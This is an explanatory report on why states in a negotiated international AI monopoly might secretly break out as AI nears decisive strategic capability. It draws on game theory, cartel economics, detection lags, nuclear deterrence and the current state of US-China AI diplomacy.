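# Breakout Incentives in a Negotiated AI Monopoly as It Nears Decisive Capability

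## What is a negotiated AI monopoly, and what counts as breaking out of it?

In a negotiated AI monopoly, states agree that only one authorised body may advance frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. That body, the authority, might be a joint laboratory that the member states fund and staff, while everyone else promises to keep their own AI less capable. Most people who propose such an arrangement fear that rival states or companies racing each other would neglect safety and build something nobody can control. No state has signed such an agreement. One worry is that members would have the most reason to cheat as AI approaches the point where its owner could dominate everyone else.

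### Monopolies, races and halts

A state or company could also end up alone at the frontier by winning the race. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) surveys the proposed strategies. It lists Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as supporters of racing ahead while slowing opponents. Other writers want a joint global project that removes the reason to race. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that favors a halt. It wants governments to prevent superintelligence, or AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone knows how to build it safely.

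In a negotiated monopoly, at least some members could build frontier AI themselves but have agreed not to. They can cheat because signing the agreement does not eliminate their engineers or chips. When a state wins a race instead, its rivals are behind because they could not go faster or because the winner held them back, and they have no agreement to break. A halt depends on the same restraint as a negotiated monopoly, but nobody advances, so there is no joint laboratory for a member to join or seize.

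Some published proposals would create a true monopoly, and others only a shared limit. The Multinational AGI Consortium, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023, is close to a pure monopoly. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs at human level across all cognitive domains.) One secure international institution would be the only place on Earth to develop advanced AI, and the signatories would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. In 2025, MacAskill and Hadshar suggested a joint project led by the United States, which would also be a monopoly, though an unequal one. They modeled it on Intelsat, the consortium through which many countries shared ownership of communications satellites from 1964.

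MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 would set a strict shared limit on AI development. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the ceiling is below models that companies had already released. People could keep using existing AI, but development would stop, possibly for decades, before any system could automate AI research.

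*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes a looser arrangement, in which several companies in more than one country share the frontier under common restrictions. The United States and China act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group, which earlier wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, presents the plan as a recommendation, not a forecast. One reader of the announcement understood the group to expect that the treaty would eventually collapse, and to value it for letting alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals its makers intend) get ahead first. The scenario also includes a longer stop, "Plan S", which one author told a reader might even be the better plan.

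Breakout is a concern under shared limits on AI as well as under a monopoly, because both depend on members holding back. But a member breaking a fixed limit only has to get far enough past it while the others comply, whereas a member trying to beat a monopoly may have to overtake an authority that is still advancing.

### Decisive strategic advantage and takeoff

Leading in AI does not necessarily mean being able to dominate rivals. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals and prevent them from catching up. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but this enormous lead did not prevent the Soviet Union from testing its own bomb in 1949. Whether AI could give anyone a decisive strategic advantage is disputed, but the argument about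 breakout requires only that governments think it might.

Takeoff is the period in which AI moves from automating AI research to far exceeding human experts. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, and a slow one lasts years. (Bostrom instead defined a fast takeoff as one lasting minutes, hours or days, and called one lasting months moderate.) During takeoff, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. Scher and colleagues think this feedback loop could yield substantially superhuman AI "in months or a few years", which covers both fast and slow takeoffs. The length of a takeoff determines how long the other members of an agreement have to notice a breach and respond.

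### Withdrawal, breakout and capture

A member can stop cooperating without cheating by openly withdrawing from the agreement and resuming its own development. This may well end the agreement, but the other members know at once and can resume their own development, so the likely result is a race rather than a victory for the member that left. The exception is a member that has prepared in secret and announces its exit only when it is already far ahead.

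Breakout is when a member secretly advances beyond the agreed limit to gain a lead the others cannot counter. It would usually involve a covert project, which is an undeclared AI programme that a member runs in breach of the agreement, perhaps with hidden chips. Governments are the most likely to attempt this. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that the US and Chinese governments could probably give a covert project more computing power and knowledge than any outsider could. Nuclear specialists often use "breakout" differently, to mean an open dash to a bomb, and call a secret one "sneak-out".

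A breach of the agreement is a breakout only if the violator is seeking a decisive lead. A company that ran a training job at twice MIRI's ceiling to sell a better translation tool would violate the agreement but gain no power over anyone. If many companies did the same, the limit would soon have little effect. An inspector who finds an illegal training run may have trouble telling whether the violator was seeking a decisive lead or something more ordinary.

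A member can break out without a covert project by capturing the joint project from inside. The members have already funded the most advanced system in the world, and the host government could send in troops to seize it. Staff loyal to one state could copy the model out or secretly train it to favour that state. Inspectors counting chips in the other member countries would find nothing wrong. True monopolies are the most exposed because they concentrate frontier development in one place. A halt leaves no advancing project to seize, and under an arrangement like Plan A, a government that seized one company would still face the others.

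### The four payoffs

Game theory offers a compact way to write down the choice that each member faces. Take two states, A and B, which have both signed. Each either complies or secretly advances, and four letters stand for how good the result is for a given state:

- C is what a member gets when both comply.
- T is what it gets from an unanswered breakout, when it advances and the other keeps its word.
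- R is what it gets from an open race, when both advance.
- S is what it gets from waiting while the other advances.

Here R stands for the race, though textbooks usually use it for the "reward" of cooperating. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first.

| | B complies | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | C, C | S, T |
| **A advances** | T, S | R, R |

The standard assumption is that the payoffs rank T > C > R > S. An unanswered breakout (T) ranks highest because it may bring dominance. Mutual compliance (C) beats a race (R) because a race is expensive and raises the risk of an accident or a war, often without giving either side a lasting lead. Racing beats waiting while the other side breaks out (S), because the state that waits may end up at the other's mercy. Even the leader has reason to fear this last outcome. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States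 paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

If B complies, A gets C by complying and T by advancing, and T is larger. If B advances, A gets S by complying and R by advancing, and R is larger. So A does better by advancing whatever B does. The same reasoning applies to B, so both advance and receive R, although both would have preferred C. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. With illustrative values of 10 for T, 6 for C, 2 for R and 0 for S, each state gets 2 instead of the 6 it would have received if both had complied.

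The temptation ratio, (T − C)/(T − R), uses the same values to measure the incentive to cheat. It divides the gain from cheating by the gap between getting away with it and being caught, assuming that being caught means a return to the open race. In the example, the ratio is (10 − 6)/(10 − 2), or 0.5. A ratio near 0 means that a successful cheat gains little over a member that complies, and a ratio near 1 means that complying brings almost none of what a successful cheat gains over the open race.

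The table simplifies by describing a single choice, whereas treaty members choose repeatedly over years and can respond to what they see. It also leaves out states that never signed. Scher and colleagues expect that an American-Chinese deal without global enforcement would be undone by the next closest developer, probably within a couple of years. The ranking is also an assumption about what governments believe. MIRI would reject ranking T above C, because it thinks superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, including whoever built it. A government that ranked C above T would have no reason to cheat on a partner it trusted, and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

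### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No such agreement exists. The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents, but neither has accepted a limit on what it may train.

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September, during the eighth round of their trade negotiations, according to China's Ministry of Commerce, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. The next exchange was due by November. According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the White House calls this a dialogue on "super intelligence", but that is President Trump's preferred name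 for AI in general and does not refer to systems beyond human ability. The White House did not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, said the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An international authority over frontier AI would be a form of global governance.

People on the Chinese negotiating side said that both countries planned to discuss specific problems in the November round, according to 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account with ties to China's state broadcaster. Its suggestions included a common classification of risks and rules on which incidents a country must report, how quickly, and what should happen if it fails to report them. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the two governments to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. *US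 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that none of this came with a commitment to slow development.

It is unclear whether that round took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, but that meeting was not a session of the dialogue. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri on what the dialogue should take up next, still described the next session as set for November. Neither government appears to have announced a result since.

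The leaders' meeting produced two statements on AI. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said the two leaders also agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That pledge covers the use of AI, not its development, and neither side has explained how it would work.

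Three days before the meeting, Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. The two countries are in the lower right-hand cell of the table, with a telephone line between them. Their leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariff cuts and the trade truce still to be decided.

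## Why would secret defection pay more as AI nears decisive capability?

A member that cheats early puts the whole agreement at risk for a small head start. A member that cheats late may need only a few months of secret work to end up dominating everyone else. The case for thinking that the temptation grows over the life of an agreement has four premises:

1. A small lead is worth little while AI is far from giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, and a great deal once it is close.
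2. The closer AI gets to that point, the less distance a covert project has left to cover, so it has to stay hidden for less time.
3. The other members can no longer punish a violator that has won decisively.
4. Each member knows that the others face the same temptation, so suspicion grows too.

Some of the premises can hold even if others fail. For example, cheating becomes more attractive if it has to stay hidden for less time, even when the prize does not change.

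### Where the argument came from

Writers on AI risk were discussing treaties by 2009, when there was still little AI to limit. That year, Carl Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* addressed a dispute over whether regulation could slow the development of human-level software. Sceptics had argued that competition between jurisdictions would defeat such regulation, and some cited failures to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The paper set out how controlling AI differs from controlling nuclear weapons.

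Two years later, in the summary of a paper on AI arms races, Shulman and Armstrong (2011) stated two of the four premises almost outright. A state with a few months of sole access to advanced AI could use it to speed up its own research, leaving rivals "many technological generations behind" even though they trailed by only months. They added that countries can punish a breach of a nuclear treaty after the fact, but a violator that had secretly sped up its research this way might withstand any later sanctions. They thought controlling AI would benefit states more than controlling nuclear weapons, but would be harder. Their summary compares the two technologies in general and does not cover how the incentive to cheat changes as an agreement ages.

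According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to the section on collaboration in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Bostrom saw a reason to start collaborating early, while nobody knows who would benefit more from it. But few people recognise the project's importance at that stage. One reader in the group concluded that only an early and "inextricably intertwined" collaboration would prevent any party from seizing dominance by cheating during development.

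Tan (2025) makes the claim about timing explicitly in a more recent mathematical model of the race, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In the model, verification slows the race during development but leaves an unstable "breakout" stage near the end. Tan assumes that the first to reach AGI gains decisive dominance and the runner-up gets roughly nothing, which is the most extreme form of the first premise.

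### What a small lead is worth

A six-month lead in AI ordinarily brings some sales and perhaps some military benefit before a rival catches up. Shulman and Armstrong expected this to change once AI could do AI research. If AI made research ten times as fast, six months would bring as much progress as five years used to, at least until rivals had comparable systems.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner says he thinks a country that falls behind on stealth or hypersonic missiles can make up for it elsewhere, but that those who have superintelligence will completely dominate those who lack it.

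Bigger stakes do not automatically make cheating more tempting, because they may also make the agreement more worth keeping. The temptation depends on whether the payoff from an unanswered breakout (T) rises faster than the payoff from mutual compliance (C). In the earlier example, T was 10 and the temptation ratio was 0.5. If T were 7 and nothing else changed, the ratio would be only 0.2.

The temptation ratio also determines how likely a covert project must be to succeed before cheating is the better choice. A project that succeeds with probability P, and otherwise brings back the open race, has an expected value of P × T + (1 − P) × R. This exceeds C when P is greater than (C − R)/(T − R), which is one minus the temptation ratio. So a government that needed an 80% chance of success when T was 7 needs only 50% when T is 10.

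*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that states' incentives to join an agreement may depend sensitively on the capability gap between the leading state and the next one. A leading state that believes it is months from dominance presumably gives up more by signing than it would have years earlier.

### How long the secret has to last

Suppose the other members take 24 months on average to discover a covert project, and their chance of finding it is the same in each month that it remains hidden. That chance is then about 4% a month, and the probability that the project stays hidden for N months is e^(−N/24), where e is about 2.718. The table holds the payoffs at 10 for T, 6 for C and 2 for R.

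| Months of secrecy needed | Chance of staying hidden | Expected payoff from cheating | Payoff from mutual compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8% | 2.7 | 6 |
| 24 | 37% | 4.9 | 6 |
| 6 | 78% | 8.2 | 6 |

The prize is the same in every row, so cheating goes from a terrible bet to a good one only because the project finishes sooner. Cheating and complying break even when the project takes about 17 months. The 24-month figure is an illustration, not an estimate of how well anyone could monitor AI.

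The time remaining could also shrink faster than the capability left to gain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed, with AI making research ten times as productive by the end. The first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. If a covert project could keep up that pace, then with the 24-month detection lag it would have a 47% chance of staying hidden throughout, or 88% if it started halfway up the scale. A real covert project would probably have fewer chips and take longer.

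This premise fits some agreements much better than others. If the authority keeps advancing and its results leak to the members, each member's starting point moves closer to decisive capability every year. A pause just short of decisive capability, like the one at the level of top human experts in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, leaves members little distance to cover from the first day. Under MIRI's much lower ceiling, the distance should stay large. The time needed to cover it may still fall because, as Gan points out, a country that keeps accumulating chips during a pause can advance faster when it cheats.

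The assumption that the chance of discovery stays constant is also questionable. The odds depend on the project's length divided by the average detection lag, so better monitoring can offset a shorter project. To hold a six-month project to the same 8% chance of going undetected as a five-year one, the other members would have to cut the average lag from 24 months to 2.4. Human inspectors would struggle to do this, but chips that report on their own use might do better. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers such near-real-time verification, under which a violator would have to complete its decisive move very quickly, "perhaps in a matter of hours".

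Discovering a secret project helps the other members only if they still have time to respond. If they need three months to restart their own development, their chance of catching a five-year project in time drops only from 92% to 91%. For a six-month project, it falls by almost half, from 22% to 12%.

### A winner nobody can punish

Countries normally enforce agreements by making violators worse off later. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps et al., 2025), AI policy researcher Miles Brundage lists ways to enforce an AI agreement, including withholding chips or switching them off remotely, imposing tariffs or embargoes, and threatening military action. These measures work only while the violator still needs other countries' goods or fears their armies. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would soon stop needing those goods or fearing those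 armies.

The same problem undermines any pledge a government might make to reassure the others that it would never use a decisive lead against them. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Oscar Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do before gaining such a lead that would bind it afterwards, since normal international pressure would no longer work. Delaney raises the possibility of building the limit into the AI itself, so that it refuses to help overthrow foreign governments and blocks attempts to create a successor without the same safeguard, but doubts that Washington would restrict itself that much.

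None of this protects a violator that the others catch early. If they discover a government's six-month project in month two, that government is as exposed to sanctions as before. Being closer to decisive capability therefore raises the value of success without reducing the penalty for failure, which is why it matters so much how long the project stays secret.

Winning might also bring losses, and that risk lowers T. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which makes a state almost sure to get its way, from an "overwhelming" one, which would let it do so with negligible losses. A state with only a decisive advantage might still lose trade and resources in a confrontation, or even a few cities if some of its rival's nuclear weapons survived.

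### Suspicion among members who would rather comply

A government that does not want dominance may still cheat because it fears S, the payoff from waiting while the other side advances. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, gives a nuclear analogy. If Russia hears that America will have nuclear weapons next year, it can surrender or make a desperate attempt to destroy the programme. A mistaken fear can also lead a government to act. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. The editors conclude that a government may attack first if it fears its rival is about to achieve a disarming first strike with AGI, even if such a strike is a fantasy.

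In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the competition for superintelligence a trust dilemma, in which states prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect others to. Such restraint could become fragile as AI nears decisive capability. Suppose a state values mutual compliance at 6, an unanswered breakout at 5, a race at 2 and waiting while the other side advances at 0. It does best to comply as long as it puts the chance that the other side is cheating below one in three. Near decisive capability, the state that waits could lose its independence, so suppose the payoff from waiting falls to −6. The state will then comply only if it puts that chance below one in nine, even though it values an unanswered breakout no more than before.

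Late in the agreement, a rival may need only six months of covert work, so clean inspections would also reassure a government less. Suppose the government starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that its rival has a covert project, and that detection takes 24 months on average. If the suspected project began five years ago, five years of clean inspections reduce that chance to about 2%. If it began six months ago, the clean inspections since then reduce the chance only to 16%.

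Governments might distrust the inspections. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* describes a scenario in which an American president considers letting China and the United States monitor each other's programmes, then realises that each would show the other a fake one. The scenario involves only twenty software engineers, who would be much easier to hide than the data centres that train frontier AI today.

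### Is there a threshold?

Delaney thinks decisive capability has no discrete threshold, although the argument so far has assumed one. On this view, the size of the capability gap matters, so the United States would not become supreme by reaching superintelligence a week before China. Delaney still puts about 70% on China expecting near-total disempowerment if the United States developed superintelligence while no other country had anything similar.

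Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it produced an extremely rapid leap in military capability and undermined nuclear deterrents. If the gains were gradual, they argue, other states would keep up through their own projects. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes could bring a decisive advantage, but he saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional without such changes.

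This objection applies more strongly to a race than to a breakout. In a race, the others keep up because they are developing AI too. Under an agreement they have stopped, so a violator could build its lead gradually for as long as it stayed hidden. Katzke and Futerman accept that gradual progress could bring a decisive advantage if a single state developed superintelligence unimpeded. They consider such unimpeded development unlikely, but a successful covert project would come close to it.

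Nuclear weapons are a harder obstacle. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a state with AGI could escape nuclear retaliation only through a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence, and he expects neither. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles at the same moment. The operation would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test beforehand. The defender could also add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or smuggle bombs into the attacker's country. North Korea has only 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, but in Fearon's view its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion.

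Fearon also points out that even a brilliant weapon design is of no military use until someone builds the factories, organises production and teaches an army to use the weapon, and that each step involves people who disagree or lack information. Suppose a violator needs two years after reaching the necessary AI to turn it into military power, and the others can still stop it during that time. A six-month project then becomes a 30-month one, and its chance of staying hidden falls from 78% to 29%. A five-year project becomes a seven-year one, with a 3% chance. The temptation still grows as AI improves, but in this example the chance of staying hidden never reaches the 50% at which cheating is worthwhile. Large weapons factories may also be easier to spot than a training run.

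AI could give a state a lot of power even without overcoming nuclear deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance" from a full "strategic monopoly". Fearon himself expects AGI to improve conventional targeting and cyberattacks, and thinks the first state to exploit it might seize marginal territory even from a nuclear power. An agreement's members would have more to fear if they had neither nuclear weapons nor a reliable nuclear ally.

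If advantage grows gradually instead of jumping at a threshold, a successful breakout is worth less, but a violator caught partway keeps some of its lead, whereas one caught just before a threshold gains nothing. If the payoff for success falls from 10 to 8 and the payoff for getting caught rises from 2 to 4, a government still needs a 50% chance of success for cheating to be worthwhile. Gradual growth also gives other states no obvious point at which to retaliate. Delaney expects that a state could exploit this by expanding its computing capacity and training runs in steps too small to provoke a response.

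If no capability threshold makes an AI decisive, the temptation to defect grows over time only if the same amount of secret work yields a larger advantage later. With steady progress, six months of secret work would give the same advantage in the tenth year of an agreement as in the first. The main reason to expect the advantage to grow is that AI may speed up AI research, so that six months of work produce more progress later on. The violator would then have much better AI, but might not be able to turn it into power before the others responded.

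In Gan's model, if the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader waits out the full term, the follower overtakes the leader after 12 months and stays ahead for about two years. The leader then restarts and still reaches the top of the capability scale first, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster. Gan therefore has to assume that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. A two-year lead would justify the risk only to a government that believed it could do something decisive in that time.

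## What does cartel theory say about when members cheat?

A cartel is a group of firms that agree to keep prices high or output low instead of competing. Each member could earn more by secretly undercutting the others, much as a state could gain by secretly advancing while its treaty partners hold back. Economists have worked out that whether firms keep such an agreement without a court to enforce it depends on how the gain from cheating now compares with what the cheat loses later. Cheating is therefore more likely when the future may be cut short, but not necessarily when the stakes are larger.

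### The critical discount factor

The two sides in the prisoner's dilemma choose once, but firms in a cartel choose every week or every year, so a firm that cheats today can expect the others to respond. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) analysed a simple response, in which all the firms cooperate until one cheats and then compete permanently. (A supergame is the same game played repeatedly.) The threat is credible because once the others are competing, each firm does best by competing too.

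The four payoffs carry over if C, T and R now stand for profits per period. The discount factor, δ, is what a unit of profit next period is worth today. If δ is 0.9, then 100 next year is worth 90 now. A firm that always complies earns C + δC + δ²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). A firm that cheats earns T once and R in every later period, which adds up to T + δR/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when

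δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

The right-hand side is the temptation ratio. In a repeated game, it is also the critical discount factor, the least patience a member needs to keep the agreement.

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, starts with two firms that sell the same product at the same cost. If they share a monopoly profit of 100, each earns 50 per period by complying. A firm that slightly undercuts the other takes almost the whole 100 for one period, after which a price war leaves both with nothing. The critical discount factor, the minimum needed to sustain collusion, is (100 − 50)/(100 − 0), or 0.5. This corresponds to an interest rate of 100% per period, so if a period is a year, almost any firm is patient enough to comply.

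If cheating goes undetected for two periods, the cheating firm takes 100 twice. The condition becomes δ² ≥ 0.5, so δ must be at least about 0.71. More generally, δ raised to the number of periods before the others respond must be at least as large as the temptation ratio. With an annual discount factor of 0.95, the two firms could sustain collusion with a detection lag of up to 13 years. If the ratio were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the limit would be two years.

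Multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change how much patience the firms need, so two firms sharing 100,000 need as much as two firms sharing 100. A more valuable AI prize therefore makes cheating more tempting only if it raises the ratio. If T rises from 100 to 1,000 while C rises from 50 to 100, the ratio goes from 0.5 to 0.9. If C rises to 900 instead, the ratio falls to 0.1.

Larger cartels are harder to hold together because each member has a smaller share to lose and more customers to steal. With n equal firms, the critical discount factor is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.67 for three members and 0.9 for ten. Unequal cartels are fragile too. Ivaldi and colleagues describe a result in which the critical discount factor equals the largest firm's share of total production capacity, as long as the smaller firms could not supply the whole market without it. A firm with 75% of the capacity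 needs a discount factor of at least 0.75 to stay in the cartel, even if it already receives 75% of the profit. By analogy, a state with three quarters of the world's AI chips would have the most to gain from cheating and the least to fear from the others' retaliation.

### Catching a secret price cut

In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) treated keeping a cartel together as a problem of information. He argued that any agreement that is profitable to violate must be enforced, and that enforcing a cartel agreement mostly means detecting secret price cuts. Once the other members discover a cut, they match it, and the cut is no longer profitable.

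A price cut is harder to hide when more customers know about it. If each customer has a 1% chance of leaking the cut to a rival, there is a 63% chance that a rival learns of a cut offered to 100 customers, and a rival is almost certain to learn of one offered to 1,000. The same arithmetic would apply to the staff of a covert AI project if they leaked independently of one another. If each person had a 1% chance of leaking, a staff of 20 would have an 18% chance of exposing the project, and a staff of 1,000 would almost certainly expose it.

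A price cut also pays only if it wins business, and rivals notice when their customers leave, but they still have to tell cheating from bad luck. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares them to a gambler who expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 with a fair die and loses 20. That could be chance, but if the gambler loses 400 out of 1,000, the die is probably loaded. A covert AI project might take nothing from the other members until it was finished, so they would have no series of losses to study. They would have to look for the chips, electricity and staff it used.

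Stigler expected a cartel that detected cheating slowly or only some of the time to set its price just a little above the competitive level, so that members would gain little by undercutting it. An AI agreement with weak inspections could similarly reduce the gain from cheating by letting all its members advance slowly, but this would also bring them closer to decisive capability.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed that a cartel may need price wars even when nobody cheats. In their model, firms see only the market price, which falls when a firm overproduces but also when demand is weak. The firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, they all compete for a fixed time and then go back to cooperating. In equilibrium, every firm knows that nobody has cheated, yet price wars still break out when demand is weak.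 If the firms stopped fighting these wars, each could overproduce and blame weak demand for the low price.

In a simplified version that Ivaldi and colleagues present, demand vanishes in some periods, and a firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether its rival undercut it. If demand vanishes 20% of the time, the minimum discount factor at which two firms can sustain collusion rises from 0.5 to 0.625. At 50% or more, they cannot sustain collusion however patient they are.

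A false alarm could do more lasting damage to an AI agreement than to a cartel. In Green and Porter's model, firms resume colluding after a price war under the same conditions as before. States that raced for a year over an ambiguous signal would return to negotiations with better AI, closer to decisive capability.

### Booms, declines and inventions

Members' temptation to cheat can change from one period to the next even if their patience doesn't. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) studies firms that know current demand but expect only average demand in the future. A firm gains more by cheating when current demand is high, but its losses in the price war that follows depend on average future demand, so the temptation is greatest in a boom. If demand is equally likely to be 50% above or 50% below average, the critical discount factor for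 two firms is 0.6 instead of 0.5.

In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, firms foresee that a boom will tempt them to cheat, so they lower their price until undercutting is no longer worth it. According to the working-paper version, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), once demand passes a certain level, the highest price the firms can sustain falls as demand rises further. A cartel can therefore survive a rise in temptation if it gives up some of its potential profit in time. An AI authority would have to find something comparable to give up, such as the most strategically useful part of its work.

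The boom in that model is temporary by assumption. Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991), in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, let firms anticipate the whole business cycle. Firms still gain the most from cheating at the peak, but cooperation is hardest to sustain when demand is falling, because a price war then destroys less future profit. For AI, this suggests that members are more likely to cheat because they expect little further benefit from the agreement than because the immediate prize is large.

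Steady growth has the opposite effect. Ivaldi and colleagues calculate that the critical factor for two firms drops from 0.5 to 0.45 if the market grows by 10% per period and rises to 0.56 if it shrinks by 10%. They add that growing markets often attract new competitors, which makes cooperation harder. Growth also helps less if it makes the punishment milder. *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle* finds that Haltiwanger and Harrington's result can reverse when firms have little production capacity, because such firms still earn something in a price war, and earn more when demand is high. Similarly, if an open AI race became more rewarding as AI improved, members would lose less by triggering one.

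The cartel model closest to a breakout concerns drastic innovation. In each period, one of two firms may make an invention that drives the other out of the market. Ivaldi and colleagues show that a 20% chance of this raises the critical factor to 0.625, and that at 50% no amount of patience can sustain collusion. The threat of a future price war deters cheating less because one of the firms may be out of the market by then.

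The value of the invention does not affect these thresholds, because a firm's chance of making it is the same whether or not the firm cheats on price. In a breakout, a member cheats to get the invention, so its value matters a great deal. Suppose δ is 0.9, so that earning 50 a period for ever is worth 500. A member that cheats earns 100 at once and nothing afterwards unless its invention succeeds. If success means taking over the existing market of 100 a period, cheating pays only if the chance of success is above 44%. If success brings 1,000 a period, the chance need only be above 4.4%.

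### When there may be no next round

The US government has bought vaccines in bulk to break up collusion among suppliers, an example that Ivaldi and colleagues take from the economist F. M. Scherer. Replacing many small orders with a few large ones gave each supplier more to gain from undercutting and made its rivals wait longer to retaliate. Decisive capability would be like a single, very large order with no later ones, since the gain from cheating would be very large and rivals would have no later chance to retaliate.

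Suppose that after each period there is a probability q that the game ends, whatever the members have done. For an AI agreement, this could mean that a state outside it gains a decisive strategic advantage. A member then weights next period's payoff by δ(1 − q) instead of δ. If δ is 0.95 and q is 0.5, the effective factor is 0.475. This is below 0.5, so the two-firm cartel collapses, although its members are as patient as before. The higher the temptation ratio, the smaller the risk of an ending that members can live with:

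| Temptation ratio | Highest chance of ending, per period, at which members comply (δ = 0.95) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47% |
| 0.7 | 26% |
| 0.8 | 16% |
| 0.9 | 5% |

Growth can offset only some of this risk. If the benefits of the agreement grow by 4% per period, the effective factor is 0.95 × 1.04 × (1 − q), where q is the chance of ending. When q is 2%, the factor is 0.97, which would support cooperation even at a temptation ratio of 0.9. When q is 50%, the factor is 0.49, too low even for the two-firm cartel. Growing benefits can therefore hold an AI agreement together in its early years but fail to do so later, when members doubt there will be another period in which to punish anyone.

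A cartel is even harder to sustain when its members can foresee the last period. Suppose a market is worth 100 in the first year, 200 in the second and 400 in the third, then disappears. Two firms share it equally and do not discount future profits. A firm that cheats in the second year gains 100 but forfeits its 200 share of the third year's profit, so it complies. In the third year, cheating gains 200 and forfeits nothing, so both firms cheat. But if both foresee this, neither has a third-year share to protect, and they cheat in the second year as well. By the same reasoning, they cheat in the first. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, this unravelling rules out cooperation from the start, however long the game.

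Cooperation can unravel without a fixed end date. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1996) describes a game that can always continue, but in which the chance of another round falls from near certainty towards one half. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If a player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 4, the temptation ratio is 0.5 and sufficiently patient players can cooperate. If the cheater gets 5, the ratio is 0.6 and the players never cooperate, even at the beginning, when another round is almost certain, because they know that the chance of continuing will eventually drop below 0.6. Similarly, an AI agreement could fail years before anyone was close to decisive capability because its members expected it to fail at the end.

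In experiments, however, people who know the number of rounds often cooperate for much of the game. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) offered an explanation in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. (David Kreps, the economist, is not the editor of the collection on AGI and international security.) Suppose one player thinks there is a small chance that the other follows "tit-for-tat", which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. Even if the other player is purely selfish, they have a reason to act like a tit-for-tat player, because their first cheat would reveal their selfishness and end the cooperation.

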